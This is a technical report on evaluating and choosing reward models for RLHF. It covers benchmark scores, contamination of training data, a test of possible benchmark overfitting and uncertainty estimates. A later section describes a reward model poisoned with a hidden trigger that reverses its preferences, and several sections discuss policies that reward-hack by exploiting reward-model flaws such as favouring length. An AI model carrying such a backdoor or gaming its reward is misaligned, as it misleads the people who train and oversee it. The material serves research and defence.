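| Reward model's base | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
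|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score gave the best result in best-of-16 sampling but barely improved the policy in PPO. A model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved the policy by about 6 points. Nine reward models matched the policy in base model and training prompts and did not have reversed labels. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO results stayed between 59.5 and 60.7. A very low score was a useful warning, but above about 50 the benchmark hardly predicted the outcome of PPO.

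The mismatch that hurt PPO was easy to miss, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT descend from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. A user who sees "Llama 3.1 8B" in the names of both a policy and a reward model can't assume that they match. But only three of the 17 reward models had this mismatch, and the experiment does not show why it mattered so much. The other benchmarks that Malik and colleagues tried had the same weakness in predicting PPO results.

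Nathan Lambert, who worked on both versions of RewardBench, makes a similar distinction in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. He recommends using the benchmark to choose a reward model for selecting among responses or filtering data.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in October 2024, between the two versions of RewardBench. PPE is designed to predict how good a language model becomes after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a given reward model. One part of it uses human votes, and the other uses answers that a program can check.

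The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and pick the better one. PPE uses 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on responses from 20 language models, with prompts in more than 121 languages. A reward model's accuracy is the share of votes it predicts correctly, excluding ties. People vote for many reasons, including style, so even an excellent judge of correctness would predict some votes incorrectly.

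The other part has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 responses, and the test's own checker marked each as right or wrong. Frick and colleagues removed prompts that were too easy or too hard for the model that answered them. The wrong responses are natural mistakes, which are closer to the errors a reward model has to score in use than the deliberate errors in some RewardBench 2 items. In 2024, the best reward model preferred the right response in 69% of pairs on average, and no model or judge exceeded 63% on the science questions.

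PPE has 32 responses per prompt, so it can also measure how accuracy changes as selection becomes stronger. For each K from 1 to 32, it draws K responses at random, selects the one with the highest reward score and records how often that response is correct. With a reliable reward model, accuracy rises with K. On the coding test, accuracy rose and then fell for many reward models, because as K grew, the top-scoring response was more often a wrong one that the reward model overrated. This is reward overoptimization on a small scale, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

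### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues also ran a training experiment to see which of their measurements predicted real results. They chose nine popular reward models, mostly with high RewardBench scores, and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response the reward model ranked highest became the chosen response, and another from its ranking became the rejected one. They then trained the Llama model on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of generating new responses during training.

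Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared nine policies, each trained from the same Llama model with a different reward model, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, was rated 1216, against 1178 for the original Llama model. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the original, at 1172 to 1176, so training with their reward models had brought no measurable benefit. Those reward models included both of Skywork's 2024 models and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. Policies trained with reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to get lower ratings.

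PPE did better, with a correlation of 0.77 between its results and the final ratings. Simple accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. Measures of whether a reward model ranked the 20 language models in the right order had almost no predictive value. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the final ratings better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. It therefore helps to compare reward models on their lowest category scores as well as their averages.

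These findings come from only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measurements before identifying the best ones, and some would have looked good by chance. The test also favored PPE, because 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool of Chatbot Arena conversations as its human votes. PPE may predict less well for a team whose prompts are very different from Chatbot Arena's.

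The base-model effect that Malik and colleagues found does not explain these results. Skywork's 8B reward model and the policy were both built on Llama 3.1 8B, but the reward model did not improve the policy. A reward model from the InternLM2 family, which has a different base, raised the policy's rating to 1204. The two experiments used different training methods, and a base-model match may matter more in PPO than in DPO.

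### RM-Bench, RMB and JudgeBench

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model confuses style with substance. It draws on prompts from the first RewardBench and gives each correct and incorrect response in three versions that differ in length and style. It then compares each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one, for a total of nine comparisons (*Open Rubric System*, 2026). The most revealing comparisons pair a short, plain correct answer with a long, polished wrong one. A reward model that has learned to favor length will get these wrong even if it does well when the two responses match in style.

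Like RewardBench 2, RMB uses prompts from WildChat, but from the part that was already public. A language model decides which responses are better, so the score measures agreement with that judge and inherits its biases. RMB includes both pairs and items with several responses, on the grounds that a reward model should pick out good responses, not just choose the better of two.

JudgeBench was made for language models that act as judges, and it pairs correct with incorrect responses to difficult questions. These models' verdicts can change when the two responses swap places. *Open Rubric System* therefore runs every comparison in both orders and counts a tie if the verdicts differ. A reward model doesn't need this correction because it scores each response separately.

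Doing well on several of these benchmarks is weaker evidence than it may appear. Malik and colleagues ran their 17 reward models on RM-Bench, both versions of RewardBench and both parts of PPE, and found a correlation of at least 0.89 between every pair of benchmarks. The models with reversed labels raised the correlations by doing badly on every benchmark, but the suites still clearly overlap in what they measure.

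### Leading scores on each benchmark

The table lists a leading score for each benchmark. The RewardBench 2 score is the highest in Malik and colleagues' table, which does not include Skywork's experimental 40M variant. The other scores come from Wizwand's *Reward modeling* page, which compiles published results.

| Benchmark | Score | Model | Date of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.8 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | July 2025 |
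| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | July 2025 |
| PPE, human votes | 79.8 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | July 2025 |
| RM-Bench | 96.0 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | July 2025 |
| RMB | 89.3 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | July 2025 |
| JudgeBench | 93.3 | OpenRS, from *Open Rubric System* | February 2026 |

The 40M variant appears in four of the six rows. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* gives the same figure for RM-Bench and reports that the variant also beat all other models on RewardBench 2, so 84.1 is not the record there. The variant's result on PPE's human votes is surprisingly high. In Frick and colleagues' 2024 tests, even a panel of language-model judges predicted only 68.6% of the votes. The variant may be much better at predicting popular taste, but overlap between its training data and the benchmark could also produce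 such a high score.

Results on RewardBench 2 are particularly easy to misread because researchers calculate them in different ways. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports 82.3 for the language model Qwen3-32B with written grading criteria, but that figure gives every prompt equal weight. Averaging its six domain scores, as RewardBench 2 prescribes, gives 79.4, compared with Skywork's 84.1. Skywork's score would rise to 88.7 if every prompt counted equally. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain. Wizwand lists a RewardBench 2 score of 92.1, but it may not be comparable with the 84.1 in the table.

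### What a score tells a user who lacks the training data

A benchmark score is good evidence that a reward model can rank ordinary responses to certain kinds of prompts. Running RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about eight minutes on a high-end GPU. A team can use the score to rule out weak models, spot a broken setup and compare candidates in the domain it cares about. For example, RewardBench 2 is a reasonable guide for choosing a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses to math questions.

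A benchmark score is harder to interpret without the training data. Suppose two reward models both score 85% on Factuality, but the first was trained on thousands of similar questions and the second mostly on code. The second model's score suggests that it can judge material unlike its training data, while the first model's score shows only that it can judge material like the examples it was trained on. The second model might be the safer choice for a team with unusual prompts, but the team can't tell which model is which without seeing the training pairs.

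Good benchmark results also don't guarantee good performance on the team's own prompts. RewardBench 2 contains only single-turn exchanges, in which the user asks once and the model answers once. It has no role-play domain, so its score is of very little use to the team from the previous section that wants to score long role-play sessions in Portuguese. The language models that wrote the benchmark's responses all came out in 2024 or earlier, and a newer policy may make subtler mistakes or write in a different style.

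Rare scoring errors matter much more when a policy is optimized against a reward model than they do in a benchmark. If one bad response in 500 has a feature that earns it an undeservedly high score, the flaw would affect about 0.6% of benchmark items with three rejected responses per prompt, too few for anyone to notice. But if all the policy's responses to a prompt are bad, such a response will turn up in about 3% of best-of-16 searches and 86% of searches through 1,000 responses. The PPO results above do not show whether training exploited such flaws, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so any later drop in quality would not appear in the figures.

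Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 10 would leave every RewardBench 2 result unchanged, including both parts of Ties. In reinforcement learning, this scaling would have the same effect as cutting the KL penalty to a tenth, unless the training code rescales the scores. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this is too crude, because errors differ in how they affect training. Misjudging a response that the policy never writes may do no harm, while overrating one that it often writes can ruin a training run.

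A team can fill some of these gaps by applying PPE's method to its own policy and prompts. It would generate 32 responses to each of a few hundred real prompts, then plot the true quality of the response the reward model scores highest as the number of candidates grows. This can reveal the early stages of overoptimization. The test is easy to run when a program can check the answers. For tasks such as role play, people have to judge the responses, which makes precise estimates expensive. With 300 labeled pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

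## Finding benchmark overlap with and without the training data

An outsider can search public training pairs for benchmark questions. If the pairs are not public, the outsider can only change the questions and see how the scores change. Researchers have done both with Skywork's models, the first in 2024 and the second in 2025, after Skywork had stopped publishing its data.

### Searching the 2024 training pairs

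In 2024, Nathan Lambert learned that some top models on RewardBench had trained on Skywork's 80,000 published pairs, and that some prompts in those pairs also appeared in the benchmark. He posted his search on GitHub as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

His script breaks every prompt into runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words. A Skywork prompt matches a RewardBench prompt if they share at least one run. The script keeps its software's default settings, which ignore capitalization, punctuation and single-character words. For example, "Write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list" and "Write a Python function that returns the largest prime below 100" match because they share a run of seven words (the "a" doesn't count), although the tasks are different.

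Each match's score is normally the number of shared runs. A shared passage of L words contains 7L − 63 runs when L is at least 13, so a copied passage scores far higher than a stock phrase. The top match, a prompt for a guessing game about the user's personality, scored 2,128. An unbroken shared passage of 313 words would give exactly that score, which rules out coincidence.

| Part of RewardBench | Matches |
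|---|---|
| Math (the subset math-prm) | 233 |
| Code, in six programming languages | 297 |
| Dangerous and offensive requests | 63 |
| LLMBar, five subsets | 36 |
| AlpacaEval, three subsets | 32 |
| MT-Bench, two subsets | 10 |
| XSTest, requests the model should refuse | 2 |

The 673 matches cover at most 23% of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. The true share is probably lower, because the script searches six parts of the Skywork set separately and can count the same prompt once for each part. RewardBench also uses the same programming problems in all six languages, and each language has 44 to 53 matches, so nearly all the code matches probably come from about 50 distinct problems.

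Lambert traced the overlap to magpie-ultra, a dataset that Skywork had mixed into its own. It was generated with Magpie, a method in which a language model, in this case Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, receives an empty chat template and writes the user's question itself. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained the model on some of the benchmark's prompts, though he adds that the origin of each prompt needs more study. Some prompts may instead have passed from training data into the benchmark, since the LLMBar questions in RewardBench include prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set. Skywork could therefore have acquired benchmark prompts without copying the benchmark, and a list of its data sources would not have revealed the overlap.

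Lambert published the matching prompts and a copy of the Skywork set with the matching pairs removed. The RewardBench leaderboard began to flag models known to have trained on the original set. Skywork also removed the matches in its own corrected version and retrained its reward models on that version.

Liu and colleagues' retrained models scored slightly higher on RewardBench than the originals, whereas they should have scored lower if the overlap had inflated the original scores. The 8B model went from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model from 93.8 to 94.3. One possible reason is that the script compared only prompts. The shared prompts may have had different responses in the Skywork set, in which case the original models would not necessarily have seen the benchmark's answers. Retraining on cleaned data is a good way to test whether an overlap mattered, but it requires access to the training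 data.

### How Skywork filtered the 2025 data

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues ran Lambert's script before training and removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt in any of their benchmarks. This filter was looser than Lambert's, which also caught shared runs of 7 to 12 words. They repeated the filtering before each round of data curation and allowed no overlap in the human-labeled pairs. About 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms.

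They later searched the responses as well as the prompts for shared runs of 5 to 13 words. A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, classed all the new matches as common phrases. Alibaba released that version of Qwen in late July 2025, so this check came after the reward models were public. Outsiders cannot repeat the check without the pairs.

Word matching finds copies but not paraphrases. "Which planet has the shortest year?" and "Name the planet that takes the least time to orbit the Sun" have the same meaning but share no two consecutive words. Wang points out that a language model can easily produce such paraphrases. Skywork's language-model check does not solve this problem, because Qwen checked only pairs whose wording already matched.

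Wang adds that matching can miss multiple-choice questions with reordered options, or with "a." in place of "A)". Lambert's script would handle the label change, because it ignores case, punctuation and single letters. It would miss a reordered question only if the text before the options and each option were all too short to contain a matching run of words. Short prompts are a bigger problem. "Name a color of the rainbow", from RewardBench 2, has only five words when single letters are ignored, so a 13-word filter would miss an exact copy, though Skywork's later search could have caught it.

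### Removing an instruction from JudgeBench

Zhilin Wang, in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, could not search the training pairs for benchmark overlap because he did not have them. He mainly suspected the 40M variant, the experimental 8B model that Skywork trained on all 40 million pairs. He suggested that Skywork had selected data that suited the benchmarks, that the data overlapped with them, or that the data had combined with something Llama 3.1 had already learned.

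As evidence about Llama, he cited its lead over Qwen3 8B, which he put at 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench when both trained on the same data. Those figures match the scores of Llama's 40M variant in Skywork's paper, but the Qwen model trained on only 26 million pairs. The gaps between the two 8B models that did train on the same data are 10.2 and 6.6 points.

Wang's experiment used 154 JudgeBench questions that come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. JudgeBench's prompts include an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK", probably so that a program can find the answer easily. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. The responses still gave the chosen letter once, so he expected a reward model to judge them equally well unless it had overfit to JudgeBench's format.

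| Reward model | Original accuracy | After the edit | Drop in points | Drop in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M variant | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 | 21 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 | 9 |
| 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 | 8 or 9 |
| 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, corrected data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 | 9 |

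The 40M variant started nine questions ahead of the ordinary Llama model and finished five behind. Wang concludes that the 40M variant is substantially more overfitted to these questions than the other models. He says that Skywork possibly, but not definitively, gamed the benchmark.

### Could the difference be chance?

The margin of error depends on how many judgments changed in each direction, and Wang gives only the totals. If the edit turned 21 of the 40M variant's correct judgments wrong and changed no others, the 13.6-point drop in accuracy has a 95% margin of about 5.4 points either way. If it turned 31 wrong and corrected 10, the margin is about 7.9 points. The drop is larger than both margins, so the edit did lower the variant's accuracy.

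The 40M variant probably lost more than the ordinary Llama model, but the evidence for this is less conclusive. The difference is 14 questions. If the two models' changes were independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 questions when all changes are losses, but about 16 when each model also gained 10. The other four drops are all between 7 and 9 questions, which suggests that there was less random change than in the second case. Wang also suspected the 40M variant before he ran the test, so he didn't pick it out afterward as the worst of five results.

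Small differences in setup also affect the scores. On the unedited questions, Liu and colleagues report 79.9% for the 40M variant, 76.6% for the ordinary Llama model and 70.1% for the Qwen model. Wang's score for the ordinary Llama model is three questions lower than theirs, and his other two scores are within one question of theirs.

### Explanations other than training on the benchmark

All five models lost accuracy, so the edit was less harmless than Wang assumed. The oldest was trained on data that Skywork released in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench came out, and it still lost 5.5 points. The altered ending may explain these losses. These reward models compute a score from the features of the last token, and the repeated letters put a clear answer near that token. A model that relied on this cue would lose accuracy when the cue was removed, even if the model had never seen JudgeBench.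 The 40M variant may simply rely on the cue more.

The weaker models also had less accuracy to lose, because guessing already gives 50%. The two 2024 models lost 60 to 65% of their accuracy above 50%, the 40M variant 45%, the Qwen model 30% and the ordinary Llama model 19%. The 40M variant is not the worst by this measure, so the case against it depends mostly on the comparison with the ordinary Llama model. That comparison is the fairest because the two models have the same base and started at a similar accuracy.

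Alternatively, the 40M variant may have learned the template but not the questions, perhaps from a dataset with the same instruction. But the sentence asking for repeated letters has 14 words that count toward a match, so Skywork's 13-word filter should have removed any training prompt that contained it. If familiarity with the template caused the drop, either the filter failed or the training data contained the instruction in different wording or in a place the filter did not search.

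Llama 3.1's training data may have included MMLU-Pro questions. That could raise accuracy on this part of JudgeBench, but it doesn't explain the gap between the 40M variant and the ordinary model, because Skywork built both on Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 is also older than JudgeBench, so its training data is unlikely to have included the template.

The two models differ by the 14 million discarded pairs that Skywork added to the 40M variant's training data with their labels swapped. Direct copies of JudgeBench pairs would not easily explain an advantage for the 40M variant. If a copy had the right label and passed Skywork's quality checks, both models would have trained on it. If it failed the checks, the swap would have taught the 40M variant the wrong answer. Only copies that began with wrong labels would have helped the 40M variant alone.

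The extra pairs also helped on RewardBench 2, which came out only a month before the models. The 40M variant scored 86.5 there, 2.4 points higher than the ordinary model's 84.1. On JudgeBench as a whole, it led by 3.4 points. At least part of the improvement therefore seems genuine.

Wang's result is reasonable evidence that the 40M variant depends heavily on the format of these questions, but weak evidence that Skywork trained on the questions themselves. A better test would add newly written multiple-choice questions, with and without the instruction. If the 40M variant lost as much accuracy on the new questions as on the old ones, the format would explain the loss. If it did much better on the old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, it probably memorized some of the old ones. Anyone with the weights could run this test. Until someone does, a team has good reason to follow Skywork's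 own advice and use the ordinary model in production.

### Labels, private tests and a standard training run

Labeling every reward model as open-source, open-weight or closed would be the quickest of the three remedies Wang proposes. It would give developers some credit for publishing their data. But honest and dishonest developers of open-weight models would get the same label, and neither would lose much if users kept choosing the highest-scoring model. Leaderboards would also have to require the exact training pairs, not just a list of sources, before calling a model open-source. A developer with business reasons for secrecy could instead let an outside auditor search its data, which would give users more information than a label.

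Private test questions would do more to prevent cheating. Wang cites Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard as an example to follow. The approach suits downloadable reward models especially well, because the tester can run them on its own computers and the developer never sees the questions. With a model behind an interface, the tester has to send its questions to the developer's servers. However, outsiders cannot check private labels for mistakes, and a developer allowed to submit many versions can keep the one that scores best by luck. Private questions also don't remove the advantage of training on similar material. A developer with a large stock of Chatbot Arena votes would do well on a secret set of Chatbot Arena votes even if it had seen none of the votes in that set.

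Training the same policy with each reward model is the hardest test to game, and it measures what most users care about, but it is expensive. It would also need at least two policies from different families, because a mismatch between the base models of the policy and the reward model can spoil PPO training, so a single policy would favor reward models from its own family. Even then, the test might not separate good reward models from one another, since the nine well-matched ones in Malik and colleagues' experiment produced almost equally good policies.

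A private test is the most practical of the three for a team choosing a reward model now, since it doesn't depend on a leaderboard.

### Faults that ordinary accuracy does not show

Even a private test reveals only the faults that its questions trigger. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which began as a semester project at ETH Zurich, examines four downloadable reward models for such faults. Two are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and a third, Beaver-7B, had safety training. Other researchers had poisoned the fourth, using a tenth of its training examples to teach it to reverse its preferences whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt.

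On ordinary pairs, the poisoned model looked like the best of the four. It agreed with the human labels on 73.9% of a set of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, while the others agreed on 53.0% to 63.8%. With the trigger present, it reversed the great majority of its correct choices. Its poor score on RewardBench 2 would deter many users, but a low score doesn't reveal a trigger, and someone could poison a stronger model that scores well.

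The other three models, including both Skywork models, had a milder weakness. Small changes in wording that kept the meaning reversed many of their correct preferences. The researchers searched for these changes, so the results show that they exist but not that they are common in ordinary text. But reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring outputs and might find the same weaknesses.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* detects the reversals with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A simple classifier using these features could usually tell altered pairs from unaltered ones, and did much better than one using the raw activity. Suppressing suspicious features or correcting the score also reduced the number of reversals without retraining the reward model. Both methods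 worked less well on paraphrases than on cruder changes, and detection became less accurate when a different language model wrote the paraphrases.

None of this required the reward models' training data. The researchers instead trained the autoencoders on Anthropic's public preference data. But they needed examples of each fault to train the classifier and the corrections, and they could produce these for the poisoned model because they knew its trigger. A team that unknowingly downloads a poisoned model does not know the trigger, so it cannot make those examples.

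## Uncertainty estimates that are computed from the training set

A team usually can't list a third-party reward model's faults in advance. If it had an estimate of epistemic uncertainty for each response, it could still treat a score with caution where the training pairs provided little relevant information. Most methods for computing this estimate need the training set, either to sum over all the pairs or to train more copies of the model.

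### The Bayesian linear head

The simplest method leaves the backbone alone and measures how firmly the training pairs fix the weights of the head. *RewardUQ* describes it as a common approach. Let z be the feature vector that the backbone computes for a prompt and response, and let θ be the head's weights, one for each feature. The score is

r = θᵀz

which means that the head multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The method starts from the assumption that each weight follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The user chooses the positive number λ, and a large λ means that the weights are probably close to zero.

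Bayes' rule combines this assumption with the labels. The probability of θ given the training pairs is proportional to its starting probability times the probability of the observed labels, which comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the result is

F(θ) = Σ −log σ(θᵀ(z⁺ − z⁻)) + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where Σ adds up all the training pairs, z⁺ is the feature vector of the preferred response and z⁻ that of the rejected one. The first term is the usual reward model loss. The most probable weights are those that minimize F, and the method uses them for the score.

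The exact distribution of θ has no convenient formula. The Laplace approximation replaces F with a quadratic function that has the same minimum and the same curvature there. This makes the distribution of θ normal, and its covariance is the inverse of the curvature. The second derivative of −log σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so the curvature of F is the matrix

H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

In this formula, w = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), where t is the gap between the pair's two scores, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ is a square table. Its entry in row j and column k is the pair's difference on feature j times its difference on feature k. If θ has covariance H⁻¹, the score θᵀz has variance zᵀH⁻¹z, so its uncertainty is

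u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

To get the uncertainty of a comparison between two responses, the user puts the difference between their feature vectors in place of z.

Once the backbone and head are fixed, the training set affects the uncertainty only through the sum in H. Each pair reduces the uncertainty along the direction in which its two responses differ. Easy pairs add little to the sum, because w is 0.25 for a pair with equal scores but 0.018 for a pair with a score gap of 4.

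The labels have no direct effect on H, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses changes neither the product nor w. A user who already has the reward model's weights would therefore need only the text of the training pairs to compute H, which is one reason to try fitting H on substitute data.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose the backbone has two features, λ is 2, and w is 1 for every pair. (*RewardUQ* also sets w to 1, so that researchers can add new pairs to H without recalculating the old pairs' weights.) The training set has 100 pairs. In 98 of them, the two responses differ by one unit on feature 1 only. In the other 2, they differ by one unit on feature 2 only.

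The sum is 98 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. Adding λ gives the diagonal matrix H = diag(100, 4), whose inverse is diag(0.01, 0.25). A one-unit difference along feature 1 therefore has an uncertainty of √0.01 = 0.1, and the same difference along feature 2 has an uncertainty of √0.25 = 0.5.

| Training set | H | Uncertainty along feature 1 | Uncertainty along feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 pairs on feature 1, 2 on feature 2 | diag(100, 4) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
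| 2 pairs on feature 1, 98 on feature 2 | diag(4, 100) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No pairs | diag(2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Now suppose the labels split evenly, so that the response with more of a feature wins half the time. In both data sets, the loss is lowest when the two head weights are zero. Two developers could then publish identical backbones and identical heads, although the correct uncertainties for one are the reverse of those for the other. No calculation on the published weights can recover H. (With the exact w, which is 0.25 when both weights are zero, the first row's uncertainties would be 0.19 and 0.63, in the same order as before.)

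H also records which features varied together. Suppose feature 1 is accuracy, feature 2 is length, and in all 100 pairs one response was both a unit more accurate and a unit longer than the other. H's diagonal entries are then 102 and its other two entries are 100. A new response that is a unit better on both features has an uncertainty of 0.1. One that is a unit longer but a unit less accurate has an uncertainty of 1, the same as if there had been no training data, because the value of accuracy and the value of length can't be estimated separately from these pairs. A policy that learns to pad its answers moves in this direction, toward longer and less accurate responses.

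A developer could publish H without the pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 features, so H would have about 17 million entries and take up about 67 megabytes, far less than the weights. Skywork's release does not include H.

### Laplace-LoRA and last-layer estimates

The same calculation works for weights deeper in the network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, apply it to reward models trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each, formed by multiplying two narrow matrices. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, treats the corrections as uncertain. Let g be the gradient of a response's score, meaning how fast the score changes as each LoRA weight changes. The variance of the score is then

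gᵀH⁻¹g

where H is now the curvature with respect to the LoRA weights. For a linear head, the gradient of θᵀz with respect to θ is z, which gives back the earlier formula. A user with the weights can compute g for any response, but H is again a sum over the training data.

Yang and colleagues subtract a penalty from each score, either the standard deviation or the variance, multiplied by a constant k that sets the penalty's strength. Suppose response A scores 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and response B scores 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the standard deviation penalty and k = 1, A drops to 2.1 and B to 2.4, so best-of-N sampling would now pick B.

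They tested this with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a proxy of only 70 million. The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. When they used the ordinary proxy to choose among very many responses, the gold score began to fall. Both penalties reduced this loss about equally. The estimate can therefore be useful when the training data is available, but the proxy was about a hundredth the size of the larger Skywork-Reward-V2 models, and the benefit may differ at that scale.

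Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, return to the features that feed the head. Their estimate is

u = b√(zᵀM⁻¹z), with M = λI + Σ (z⁺z⁺ᵀ + z⁻z⁻ᵀ)

where b is a number that depends on the training data and the desired confidence level. They prove that, with high probability, the true reward lies within u plus a constant of the predicted one. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so for a real model it is a motivation for the formula and does not guarantee the bound.

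M adds up individual responses, while H adds up differences within pairs, so they can give very different uncertainties. Suppose every response in 100 pairs has a length of one unit. With λ = 2 and b = 1, M's entry for length is 202, which gives an uncertainty of 0.07 for one unit of length. H's entry is only 2, because no pair differed in length, and this gives an uncertainty of 0.71. H is closer to the truth here because the labels contained no information about length. M measures resemblance to the training responses, which may not be enough to show that the model learned how to score a feature.

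Zhang and colleagues say that their method fits easily into any existing trained reward model. This is true computationally, since the method needs no second reward model and M⁻¹ can be computed before policy training starts. But computing M requires every chosen and rejected response in the training data, so the user of a third-party model cannot compute it without that data.

Their training method, AdvPO, chooses the policy that does best against the worst plausible head. After some algebra, its objective becomes

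average score advantage over reference responses − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g) − KL penalty

Here g is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, which can be any acceptable answers. The penalty therefore applies to shifts that many responses share. If half the responses moved one unit up along a poorly covered feature and half moved one unit down, each response would be uncertain on its own, but the average shift and the penalty would be zero. Reward hacking often moves most responses in the same direction, such as toward greater length, and AdvPO would penalize that shift.

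In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, the estimate rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries of Reddit posts. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labelers judge the results. On the summaries, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO in 75% of comparisons and lost in 18%. Much of that lead came from the reference responses, because AdvPO won only 55% and lost 39% against a version of PPO that also used them. On Anthropic's dialogue data, AdvPO won 31% and lost 20% against ordinary PPO, and won 35.5% and lost 25% against PPO with reference responses. The rest were ties.

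### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

When a reward model's score is uncertain, a team can get a judgment from a stronger model instead of lowering the score. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before judging. The reward model handles the pairs with low uncertainty, and DeepSeek-R1 judges the others.

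Xu and colleagues' reward model reads the prompt and both responses together and returns one preference score. An ordinary reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, which they argue makes the uncertainty of a single score ill-defined. A preference score doesn't have this problem.

To make the uncertainty depend on distance from the training data, they use a method called the spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP). Spectral normalization limits how strongly a layer can stretch its input, which helps to keep unlike texts apart in feature space. A fixed set of random cosine functions then turns the feature vector h into a new vector φ. After training, the program makes one more pass over the training pairs to compute

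H = Σ w φφᵀ + τI and u = √(1 + λφᵀH⁻¹φ)

The weight w is the same as in the Bayesian linear head, but τ replaces the λ used there, and λ now only scales the result. The model divides its raw preference score by u, which is 1 when there is no uncertainty. With u = 1.4, a raw score of 2 becomes 1.43, and the predicted probability falls from 0.88 to 0.81.

Xu and colleagues trained the model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 public pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. Its uncertainty estimates were higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on HelpSteer2-Preference, and its accuracy was lower where uncertainty was higher. They then sent pairs with uncertainty above a chosen threshold to DeepSeek-R1 and compared the results with those from sending the same number of randomly selected pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

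| Pairs sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |

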